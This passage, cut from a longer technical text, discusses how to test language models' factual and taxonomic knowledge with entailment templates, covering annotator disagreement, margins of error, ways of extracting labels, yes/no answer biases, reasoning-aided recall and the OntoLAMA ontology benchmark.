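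More context did not reduce disagreement among raters either. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski replaced a word with a related one, such as its hypernym, and showed raters the two words alone, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words alone, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. Tiredness from reading longer texts may explain part of the rise. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for templates, whose sentences are short and give little context.

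A year later, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. It includes 1,599 items from MNLI and 1,514 from SNLI, an earlier crowd-written dataset with image captions as premises. In one item, the premise is that a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

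Nie and colleagues found these high rates in a sample limited to items on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, assuming no other item's label would have changed.

The same study gives an estimate of how often annotators make careless mistakes. Even after passing a test and receiving training, individual annotators levelled off at about 92% correct on items where more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed. If two annotators were each right 94% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 89% of instances, the level estimated above for the template suite. Careless mistakes could therefore explain all the disagreement in the suite, but so could a minority of templates on which the two annotators always differed.

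For knowledge templates, the important difference between annotators is how readily they bring in outside facts. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the reasons that annotators wrote beside their labels. Four people labelled the same 115 items. One relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and two others did so in 20% and 16%. An annotator who uses world knowledge less often might well answer neutral for Lahore while knowing exactly where it is.

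Annotators can disagree about a label and still be confident in their answers. Riedler and colleagues collected new labels for 225 SNLI items originally labeled neutral. The five annotators were unanimous on 105 of the items, and the majority chose entailment for 31. When they split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.7 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.4 for unanimous items. Neutral instances in a template suite probably need the closest check, because annotators differ over which assumptions are reasonable.

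It is hard to predict from an item's wording whether people will disagree about its label. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that negation, quantifiers and similar features account for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between ChaosNLI items. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, list ten sources of disagreement, some in the meaning of the sentences and others in annotators' biases or the design of the task.

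Separating mistakes from real differences of opinion requires reviewing the labels a second time. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI items and give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They no longer endorsed 221 of their own 1,933 label-reason pairs. Removing those pairs raised agreement, measured on a scale similar to kappa, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only pairs that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, so some disagreement remained.

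Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, further divide labelling errors into those caused by a difficult item, those caused by a lasting trait of the annotator, and momentary slips. In their illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The same annotator first accepts and later rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. Asking the same person twice distinguishes lasting errors from momentary slips, which a single round with two annotators cannot do.

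### How precise a score is

If all the labels are correct and a model gets 50 of a template's 100 instances right, its score is 50%. If the instances were independent draws, the standard error of that score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way. At a score of 90%, the margin would be about 6 points.

Instances of one template are not independent. Tarunesh and colleagues tested BERT on the premise that one person, but not another, has a certain profession, and the hypothesis that the second person has it. When the names were male, BERT correctly answered "contradiction" for 92% of the instances about professors and none of those about engineers. After BERT has failed on a few instances about engineers, more of them with different first names add almost no information.

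Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of instances by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of instances that share a filling, such as one profession or one city, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. BERT's results for the 16 professions imply a ρ of about 0.5. If ρ is also 0.5 for 100 instances made from 20 cities and five names, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 instances then give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the margin at 50% grows from 10 points to 17. Using 50 names instead of five makes 1,000 instances but only shrinks the margin to 16 points, and adding cities would shrink it far more.

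These margins apply to conclusions about cities in general. They don't account for wrong labels, which matter most for strong models. If 5% of a template's labels are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 95%, and a model that scores 98% must have given answers that match some of the wrong labels.

### A checking procedure

These problems suggest a different check from five random instances per template:

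1. Check the fact table before filling any slots. Compare each row with a second source, record the date, and drop shared names and disputed places.
2. Write down how much outside knowledge the annotators may use. "Assume that the reader knows which country each city is in" would remove most of the doubt about Lahore.
3. Draw about 30 instances from each knowledge template, with a different fact in each as far as possible. Eleven templates give 330 instances. At the 10 to 20 seconds per item that was typical for Nie and colleagues, that is one to two hours' work for each annotator.
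4. Show each instance twice, some weeks apart, first as it stands and then with the background fact added to the premise. An annotator who changes from neutral to entailment probably lacked the fact or was unwilling to supply it. One who still answers neutral has found a fault in the template or has a stricter idea of entailment, and a written reason will usually show which.
5. Use at least five annotators, and let them review their own and each other's answers as in VariErr. Keep a template if most of them accept its label. If they remain split, drop it or report the split beside the model's score.
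6. For each template, publish the number of human answers that match its label, with a margin of error. Give kappa only for the suite as a whole.
7. Store the background fact with every instance and calculate the model's margin of error by resampling whole facts, so that fifty sentences about Mombasa count as one test of Mombasa.

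## How a model's answer is obtained and how this changes the score

To score a model on a template, the tester has to convert its output, such as BERT's probabilities or a chat model's text, into entailment, contradiction or neutral. Testers mostly do this with a classifier trained on MNLI, a comparison of label words, or a prompt with lettered options. The choice of method can affect the score because a model may have a fact but fail to use it under one of these methods.

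### A classifier trained on MNLI

Tarunesh and colleagues used classifiers for their whole suite. They downloaded RoBERTa and a newer model, DeBERTa, in versions that others had already fine-tuned on MNLI. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT themselves, going through the MNLI training pairs three times and keeping the version that did best on separate pairs. Such a classifier reads the Lahore pair as one sequence, and its added output layer computes a score for each label: z_E for entailment, z_C for contradiction and z_N for neutral. The program turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1,

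p(y | P, H) = exp(z_y) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_N))

and reports the most probable label.

If the scores were 1.0, 0.2 and 1.1, the probabilities would be 39% for entailment, 18% for contradiction and 43% for neutral. The program would output neutral, and the instance would count as wrong, just as it would if the classifier had put 99% on neutral. A small change in the output layer could make the answer correct without changing what the network has stored about Lahore.

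Doing better on MNLI doesn't necessarily help with the templates. DeBERTa labels 91% of MNLI pairs correctly, about one point more than RoBERTa, and scores 69.9% on the suite against RoBERTa's 68.2%.

### Comparing label words

A pretrained BERT can assign labels without an added output layer if the tester presents the pair as a sentence with a gap: "Patrick lives in Lahore? ___, Patrick lives in Pakistan." The tester chooses a word for each label, such as "Yes" for entailment, "No" for contradiction and "Maybe" for neutral. If w(y) is the word for label y, and q(w | P, H) is the probability that the model gives to word w in the gap, then

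p(y | P, H) = q(w(y) | P, H) / [q("Yes" | P, H) + q("No" | P, H) + q("Maybe" | P, H)]

With only two labels, the formula for entailment becomes q("Yes") / (q("Yes") + q("No")). For a GPT-style model, the tester puts the gap at the end and compares the probabilities of the next word.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.20, "No" 0.04 and "Maybe" 0.06, and spreads the other 0.70 over words like "So". The formula ignores those other words and gives entailment 67%. This method needs no labelled training data, so the answer reflects pretraining alone. Testers can also train the model on a few examples, which considerably raises scores on OntoLAMA, a test of category membership that uses label words.

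However, a model may give "Yes" a high probability in that position whatever the sentences are. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) describes a correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. The tester measures the same probabilities with meaningless text in place of the real sentences, then divides the original probabilities by these. If the meaningless version gave "Yes" 0.30, "No" 0.05 and "Maybe" 0.05, the corrected shares for the example would be 25%, 30% and 45%, and the label would change from entailment to neutral. The paper also cites a finding that models split their probability between different wordings of one answer. A model that gives "Right" a higher probability than "Yes" would lose credit for entailments.

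### Prompting for a lettered option

Current chat models can follow written instructions, so the prompt can contain the premise, the hypothesis, a question about how they are related, and the possible answers: (A) the hypothesis follows, (B) the premise rules it out, (C) the premise leaves it open. A program then looks for the letter in the reply.

In multiple-choice tests, models can favor an option because of its letter or its position in the list. To guard against this when testing what a model knew, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions to which the model gave the same answer each time (*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*).

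The tester can put a few solved pairs before the test pair. A solved pair about Porto and Portugal would show the model the format and that it may use geography, which an instruction might leave unclear. But the examples can skew the answers towards the label that occurs most often among them and towards the label of the last one, so the tester should balance their labels and vary their order.

Some replies contain no usable answer. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models yes-no questions about inferences with words like "probably", and counted anything other than a clear yes or no as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no clear answer to 61.5% of the questions and scored 20%, although it was right on about half of those it did answer. Qwen3 4B failed to follow the yes-or-no format up to 96% of the time, so Hasan's team had to restrict its output to those two words.

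Finally, the model may write out its reasoning before it picks a letter. Many recent models have a switch for this, which lets testers compare the same model with reasoning on and off. However, *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models can keep writing out inferences after the tester turns reasoning off, more often when the answer format is more open. An ordinary request to think step by step can also bring the reasoning back.

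### "Neutral" does not mean "I don't know"

Neutral means that a reader with the permitted background knowledge could not tell from the text whether the hypothesis is true. Someone who has never heard of Lahore cannot judge this, but neutral is still the best label available to them in a test with only three.

A classifier can't abstain. Its probabilities may be close together because it lacks a fact or because MNLI's annotators were divided about similar pairs. With a prompted model, the tester can add a fourth option, "I don't know the facts needed to decide."

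Song and colleagues tried something similar with yes-no questions. They first asked the questions in a way meant to avoid bias and sorted them by whether a model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or admitted ignorance. They then asked them again in yes-no form, with and without the option "Unanswerable". On questions where GPT-4o had admitted ignorance, the extra option replaced 55% to 62% of its "no" answers and 34% to 44% of its "yes" answers. On questions it had answered correctly, the option replaced only 3% of its correct "yes" answers and 7% of its correct "no" answers.

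Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer much more readily. It withdrew 94% of its "no" answers where it lacked the knowledge, but also 60% of its correct "no" answers where it had it. An explicit "don't know" option therefore helps with some models, but with others it mostly measures how readily they decline to answer.

### Further training without new facts

If wrong answers on knowledge templates came only from missing facts, training on unrelated inferences should leave the score roughly unchanged. Tarunesh and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, then trained each further on one of three other inference datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy on the taxonomic templates, in percentage points.

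| Further training data | What the pairs are about | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPPRES | what a sentence implies or takes for granted, in generated sentences | +12.1 | +4.6 |
| CLCD | logical words and comparisons, in generated sentences | −3.4 | −12.7 |
| ANLI | longer texts, with hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model | −4.4 | −16.3 |

In a typical IMPPRES pair, the premise is that all teenagers criticise Guy and the hypothesis is that some do. Training on thousands of such pairs gives a model no information about robins or feathers, so BERT's gain of 12.1 points must have come from a change in how it assigns labels. Some of its earlier wrong answers were therefore not due to a lack of factual knowledge.

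RoBERTa got worse at everything after training on ANLI, so the losses probably don't mean that the models forgot facts. Its accuracy fell by an average of 16.6 points across the eight types of inference for which the paper gives changes, almost the same as on the taxonomic templates. On numerical templates, which need no facts about the world, it fell by 24.5 points. A RoBERTa trained on ANLI together with MNLI and two other datasets scored 71.1% on the whole suite, 2.9 points above the MNLI version. Training on ANLI alone at the end may have caused the harm by undoing some of what the model had learned on MNLI.

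These changes may also rest on very few templates. The published averages seem to come from the smaller suite, which has only six taxonomic templates. If the changes do too, RoBERTa's loss of 16.3 points could result from one template dropping from 98% to 0% while the other five stayed the same. The paper doesn't give the corresponding changes for world templates.

### Does training on the templates reveal knowledge?

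Tarunesh and colleagues trained RoBERTa on small portions of the suite and tested it on a separate 20% of the instances. After MNLI training, RoBERTa needed only 1% of the suite as training data to score 100% on the world templates and on every other type except taxonomic, numerical, quantifier and implicature templates. Without MNLI training, it did very badly after 1% but came close to 100% after 2%, or about twenty instances per template.

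The improvement did not show whether RoBERTa already had the facts or had learned the sentence patterns. It improved just as sharply on templates that need no background facts, including some that it had mostly failed before. On those templates, the examples must have taught it either to draw the inference or to recognise the sentence pattern.

Another experiment supports the pattern-learning explanation. Tarunesh and colleagues trained RoBERTa on most of the suite, leaving out one type of inference at a time. Accuracy on the omitted type averaged 70.5% for the model with MNLI training and 64.8% for the one without, compared with close to 99% on the types in the training data. Learning the general format was therefore not enough for near-perfect scores on unfamiliar templates. In another test, training on a single other type raised accuracy on numerical templates by an average of 12.9 points,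 though the training sentences contained hardly anything relevant to numbers. The researchers attribute this gain to accidental patterns.

However, performance fell most on seven template types when the researchers left them out of training, and neither taxonomic nor world templates were among them. This would make sense if the model already had the facts and could learn the rest from templates of other types.

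The split between training and test instances makes all these results weaker evidence that the models knew the facts from pretraining. If a template has 20 cities, 20 random training instances will mention about 13 of them. RoBERTa could then learn where those cities are from the training data, and the test would include the same cities with different first names. A better experiment would train on 25 cities and test on 25 others, with both right and wrong countries in the hypotheses. High accuracy on the new cities would have to come from pretraining, because neither the wording nor the training examples would reveal the answers.

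### Different words in the same template

The same model can pass or fail a template depending on the words in its slots. In the profession template described earlier, BERT scored 0% with male engineers and 92% with male professors, on 100 instances each that differ only in the names. Gender also affected the score, which for politicians was 2% with male names and 35% with female names.

Another template pairs a premise such as "Ann is big. Mary is bigger" with the hypothesis that Mary is bigger than Ann. BERT scored between 0% and 3% when the adjective was "big" but 99% or 100% when it was "creepy", and the gender of the names made almost no difference.

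Neither template needs a background fact, so ignorance can't explain the failures. Similarly, BERT might fail on Mombasa and pass on Porto because of word associations, even if it had learned where both cities are. Testers can check for this as they would with annotators, by adding the background fact to the premise. If the model still fails, they shouldn't count the original failure as a missing fact.

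In the newer models that Hasan and colleagues tested, the wording of the question matters more than the words that fill the slots in its template. They made 14,320 questions from fifteen templates. Changing the occasion, for example from a party to a meeting, changed a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average. Replacing the letters X and Y with names from any of seven national groups changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points for 23 of the 29 models.

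Average accuracy was also similar across five positive phrasings, at 68% to 71%. It was between 49% and 58% for four negative phrasings, but fell to 29% for a fifth, which began "Does it not follow that". Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored at least 60 points lower on that wording than on the other negative forms. Many people would hear "Does it not follow that…?" as an invitation to agree, so some of these answers may not be mistakes. Entailment tests should therefore use positively worded questions.

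### Recall through reasoning

Written reasoning helps with problems that have several steps, but it is less obvious why it should help with a question like who the tenth king of Nepal was, since there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Switching reasoning on does not change a model's parameters, so any difference must come from access to stored facts or from working out the answer.

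They used 1,000 questions from each of two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both collections, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Some correct answers were thus practically out of reach without reasoning, even with many attempts. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped recall.

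The researchers ran two further experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the cause. In one, they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation while it processes the filler. In the other, they extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For the Nepal question, a list of the first nine kings was enough for the model to name the tenth.

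The recalled facts can also be false. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct after 71.1% of reasoning texts with only true facts and 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Part of that gap exists because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar benefit. They compared answers after an empty reasoning section, after ordinary reasoning, and after reasoning with the added request "think step-by-step". The figures are percentages of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. (They did not report GPT-5.2 without reasoning.)

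| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8 | 91.5 |

Without reasoning, GPT-OSS missed 54.8% of the questions. Reasoning raised its score by 14.9 percentage points, so at least a quarter of those misses were not due to a lack of knowledge, setting lucky guesses aside.

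Ma and Hewitt then rewarded GPT-OSS for correct answers to TriviaQA training questions. Its score with reasoning rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It may have learned some facts from the training questions, so the rise from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a separate collection, is better evidence of improved access to facts it already knew. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies the same kind of training to models that must answer without reasoning first, to test whether direct recall improves too.

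In all these experiments, the model has to produce a name or a date. An entailment template already contains the answer, since "Pakistan" is in the hypothesis, and recognising an answer may be easier than producing it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured both recognition and production in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it, without reasoning, when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of which ran in reverse, from the article's object to its subject.

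GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when questions were in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed. With multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Recall failures should therefore be somewhat rarer on entailment templates than on open questions, though probably not absent.

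For the Lahore pair, a wrong answer without reasoning is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, and a wrong answer with reasoning is stronger evidence. But a right answer with reasoning is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact, because it may have worked the fact out or guessed it from other facts. Calderon and colleagues excluded reasoning from their storage test for this reason. Testers also can't use pass@k unchanged with three labels, because random guessing would produce the correct label at least once in ten attempts 98% of the time.

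### Facts that models hold but do not state

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure the difference. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question they take a set of correct and incorrect answers, let some method score each one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

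One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When the answers were scored by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to write them, "Volvo" scored higher than three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" scored higher than none, so K was 3/8.

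The researchers then asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of the word "True". This method scored 5/8. A small classifier that read the model's activations ranked every pair correctly.

This comparison covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using about 1,700 questions and 1,000 sampled answers to each. K was on average 40% higher for the classifier than for the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

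The classifier was trained on about 2,000 other questions, so it might have learned general signs of a plausible answer. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by having the classifier rank answers to the same question, many of which were plausible enough for the model to have written. The result covers only fairly small models and four relations, such as author and record label.

The most useful finding for entailment tests is that judging an answer worked better than writing one. The probability of "True" was the best output measure for every model and relation. A model also judges a given statement when it assigns an entailment label, so an entailment test should miss fewer facts than a fill-in-the-blank test. The gap between "True" and the classifier suggests that it will still miss some.

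*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to bring out such facts through training. The trained model receives a question with a few related but insufficient facts and writes further facts that might connect them. A copy without this training then answers using both sets of facts. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of multi-step questions from 24.4% to 31.3%. A language model classified more than half of the added facts as ones that direct questions had failed to elicit. That share depends on how reliable the classifications are, and the training questions may have taught the model a few of the facts. Still, the result suggests that asking directly, with a single wording, is a poor way to establish that a model lacks a fact.

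### The tendency to answer "no"

Many testers replace the three labels with a yes-no question, such as "Does it follow that Patrick lives in Pakistan?" A model may then say "no" because it favours the word. Song and colleagues measured this by asking each question twice, once for a yes or no and once with two lettered statements that mean the same. For each format they calculated

Δ = accuracy when "no" is correct − accuracy when "yes" is correct

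and took half the difference between the yes-no Δ and the lettered Δ as their measure of negative bias. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on seven datasets. The bias was strongest on questions where the model had admitted ignorance, and there it was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. For every model except Mistral, simply listing "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options reduced the excess of negative answers in most cases.

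This affects right answers as well as wrong ones. If the name Lahore never appeared in a model's training data and the model tends to answer "no", it will get the Pakistan item wrong and the Norway item right. The wrong answer fairly reflects the model's ignorance, but the right answer is no evidence that it knows where Lahore is.

Written reasoning usually made the negative bias worse, even though it helped recall. The results may differ because Song and colleagues asked models that predate the reasoning switch to think step by step, while the recall experiments mostly used models trained to reason. The recall experiments also asked for names and dates, so the models could not favour "no" as an answer. It would be worth repeating the bias test on the newer models before assuming that reasoning makes a yes-no entailment test more accurate.

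*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) argues that models favour "no" whatever it means. In tasks on legal texts, including two inference tasks, Braun changed questions like "Valid or void?" into yes/no questions like "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models gave the answer equivalent to the second option more often after the change, by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times with the original wording and answered "no" 2,145 times with the new one.

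Another of Braun's wordings was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o had chosen the first option in the original question, the equivalent of "valid", 2,129 times. If its answers were consistent, it would have answered "no" equally often, but it gave that answer only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an increase in "no" by comparing it with the 1,265 choices of the opposite option. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the option with the same meaning. Both rewordings moved answers away from the option that came first in the original question, so a preference for the first option may explain part of the effect.

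Hasan and colleagues found that some models favor "yes" and others favor "no". They measured this as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always says "yes" scores +1 and one that always says "no" scores −1. Qwen3 0.6B scored +0.84, the small Gemma 4 E2B −0.66, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and Sonnet 4.6 +0.10.

They recommend reporting the lower of the two accuracies. On that measure, only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 50%, the level expected from tossing a coin. For the Lahore template, it would be the lower of a model's accuracies on right and wrong countries. A model that answers "no" to every pair, or "entailment" to every pair, then scores 0% instead of 50%.

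## Testing whether a model knows what kind of thing something is

One of the two patterns in Tarunesh and colleagues' taxonomic templates goes from a thing's properties to its category. The premise is "A has these properties" and the hypothesis is "A is a type of B". For example, the premise might be "Robins have feathers and a beak" and the hypothesis "Robins are a type of bird".

### When properties are enough to identify a category

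Inferring a category from properties requires a background fact of the form "only Bs have this property", while property inheritance requires "all Bs have this property". Feathers identify a bird, at least among living animals, but a beak doesn't, because turtles and octopuses have beaks too. An encyclopedia's list of typical bird properties gives little information about which of them are unique to birds.

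If the properties are only typical of a category, the inference is a guess, though sometimes a good one. Suppose a reader thinks of 100 kinds of animal, of which 20 are birds, and 18 of the birds and 12 of the others can fly. Then 18 of the 30 flying kinds, or 60%, are birds. If 16 of the flying birds and one of the other flying kinds build nests, a flying animal that builds nests has a 16/17, or 94%, chance of being a bird. That may be enough for "most likely true" under the PASCAL definition, but the figure depends on which animals the reader thinks of, and would be much lower if they counted every species of wasp.

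If the animal is invented, a model can't rely on what it has learned about a real one, such as a robin. "Morvels have feathers" entails "Morvels are a type of bird", "Morvels lay eggs" neither entails nor contradicts that statement, and "Morvels have gills" contradicts it.

Across the six taxonomic templates from 2021, BERT labelled 49% of the instances correctly, DistilBERT 60% and RoBERTa 68%. These averages combine the membership pattern with the property inheritance pattern, so they don't show how well any model identifies categories. If three templates followed each pattern, a model that was always right on one pattern and always wrong on the other would score 50%, about the same as BERT.

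DistilBERT's lead over BERT is also hard to explain by greater knowledge. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, so it would be odd if it had learned more about animals. Its 11-point lead is smaller than the 16.7 points that a single template contributes, and BERT gained about as much from further training on sentences unrelated to animals.

### Taking categories from an ontology

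A simpler membership template leaves out the properties. The premise is "x is a C", the hypothesis is "x is a D", and the background fact is that every C is a D. Like "Patrick" in the Lahore pair, x doesn't identify anything in particular, so the model needs the premise to judge the hypothesis.

*Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this template for OntoLAMA, a large set of tests built from facts in ontologies. An ontology is a catalogue of categories whose relations are written in formal logic, so that a program called a reasoner can derive further facts from those people entered. The relation "every C is a D" is called subsumption and written C ⊑ D. It holds if the set of Cs lies inside the set of Ds in every situation the ontology allows.

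The facts came from four ontologies. Schema.org has 894 categories for describing the contents of web pages, such as events and businesses. DOID covers 11,157 human diseases, FoodOn has 30,995 categories of food and food sources, and the Gene Ontology (GO) has 43,303 categories for genes and what they do.

Most of the pairs use the categories' names. Others use a logical definition, which a program has to turn into English. He and colleagues wrote rules for this, of which these are the main ones:

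| Logical form | Meaning | English |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C | whatever is not a C | "not C" |
| ∃r.C | whatever has relation r to at least one C | "something that r some C" |
| ∀r.C | whatever has relation r only to Cs | "something that r only C" |
| C ⊓ D | whatever is both | "C and D" |
| C ⊔ D | whatever is at least one of them | "C or D" |

FoodOn, for example, defines a sunflower seed as Seed ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.HelianthusAnnuus. The program splits this into its smallest parts and looks up their names. It turns the second half into "something that derives from some helianthus annuus", then replaces "something" with "seed" to get "seed that derives from some helianthus annuus". *DeepOnto* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a software package that now includes these rules. One of its examples is "food product that derives from invertebrate animal or vertebrate animal", which is correct but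 unnatural.

### Why silence does not make a statement false

A test also needs pairs in which the hypothesis doesn't follow, and an ontology is a poor source of these. It contains only what people have entered and what follows from that, so many true statements are missing. In He and colleagues' example, an ontology lists only chicken as an ingredient of paella. Under the open-world assumption, a program can't conclude from this that "paella contains chorizo" is false. Likewise, if an ontology doesn't link two categories, one may still belong to the other.

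He and colleagues deal with this by treating two categories as having no members in common if they meet two conditions, which together define "assumed disjointness":

1. If the statement "nothing is both a C and a D" is added to the ontology, each category can still have members.
2. The ontology has no named category that falls under both C and D.

"Robin" and "bird" fail the first condition. If every robin is a bird and nothing is both, there can't be any robins. "Pet" and "bird" fail the second if the ontology lists budgerigars under both. "Robin" and "lorry" pass. Running a reasoner for every candidate pair would take too long in a large ontology, so the program replaces the first condition with quicker checks that neither category contains the other and that no listed individual belongs to both.

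For simple categories, about half of the negative pairs combine two random categories, like "robin" and "lorry". The other half are siblings, which share a parent category, like "robin" and "sparrow". Sibling pairs are harder because both words belong to the same subject, so a model can't rule them out by subject alone.

The negatives for definitions come from replacing one part of a definition. In an example from He and colleagues, replacing "seed" with "fruit" in the sunflower definition gives the supposedly false statement that a sunflower seed is a fruit that derives from the sunflower plant. Botanists would object, because the striped object that shops sell as an unshelled sunflower seed is a whole fruit, and the seed is the kernel inside. Neither condition catches this mistake if the ontology doesn't mention that fact, and a model with good botanical knowledge could lose a point.

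Assuming that two concepts are disjoint is also stricter than necessary, since a negative pair only requires that the first doesn't entail the second. Some but not all bakeries are cafés, so "x is a bakery" entails neither "x is a café" nor "x is not a café". The answer "no" is therefore right if it means "this doesn't follow" but wrong if it means "x is not a café", and OntoLAMA has no neutral label to separate these two meanings.

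However, the second condition excludes a useful kind of negative. "x is a bird" doesn't entail "x is a robin", but robins fall under both categories, so the pair can't be used as a negative. A model can therefore do well on OntoLAMA without having to reject an inference from a wider category to a narrower one.

### What RoBERTa scored on OntoLAMA

He and colleagues put each pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "It is a robin? ___, it is a bird", and compared the probabilities of words like "Yes" and "No". They used six combinations of sentence and label words. They tested RoBERTa without MNLI training, first with no examples and then after training it on a few pairs for each label. For comparison, they gave it MNLI pairs with the neutral ones removed. The table shows the average accuracy of RoBERTa-large in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

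| Source of the pairs | No examples | 4 per label | 128 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, without neutral pairs | 68.7 | 78.1 | 93.0 |
| Schema.org | 61.7 | 69.4 | 92.9 |
| DOID | 59.8 | 74.0 | 93.4 |
| FoodOn | 60.1 | 71.6 | 92.2 |
| GO | 54.6 | 67.6 | 91.0 |
| FoodOn, with definitions | 56.1 | 64.1 | 88.4 |
| GO, with definitions | 50.4 | 56.9 | 90.2 |

With no examples, RoBERTa scored 54.6% to 61.7% on simple categories and 68.7% on ordinary inference (MNLI). He et al. conclude that the model has less background knowledge of categories than of what MNLI requires. These scores support that conclusion only weakly, because they depended heavily on the choice of prompt. On FoodOn, their standard deviation across the six prompt combinations was 8.8 points, more than the gap between FoodOn and MNLI. After 128 examples per label, the gap had almost disappeared, and RoBERTa scored 91.0% to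 93.4% on simple categories.

The best evidence against treating the first column as a measure of knowledge comes from a version of RoBERTa trained on medical papers and clinical notes. It should know more about diseases than ordinary RoBERTa, yet with no examples it scored 49.7% on DOID, no better than chance. After 128 examples per label it scored 96.3%, three points above ordinary RoBERTa, so its low starting score must have been due largely to the prompts.

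As with training on template suites, it is hard to tell whether the examples revealed knowledge or taught something new. The 256 training pairs can't have taught RoBERTa the categories of thousands of diseases, but they may have taught it general signs of a correct pair, such as a hypothesis with a short, broad name. He and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. With the same 256 pairs, it reached 66% to 73% on simple categories, so some of the pairs are fairly easy to guess from word associations. RoBERTa's lead of 20 points or more probably comes from what it learned in pretraining.

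He et al. also tried stating the background fact directly, as "C is a kind of D", with no premise. This worked less well than the template in pilot experiments. Perhaps the template with "Yes" in the gap was more like the text RoBERTa was trained on.

### Whether success carries over to other wordings

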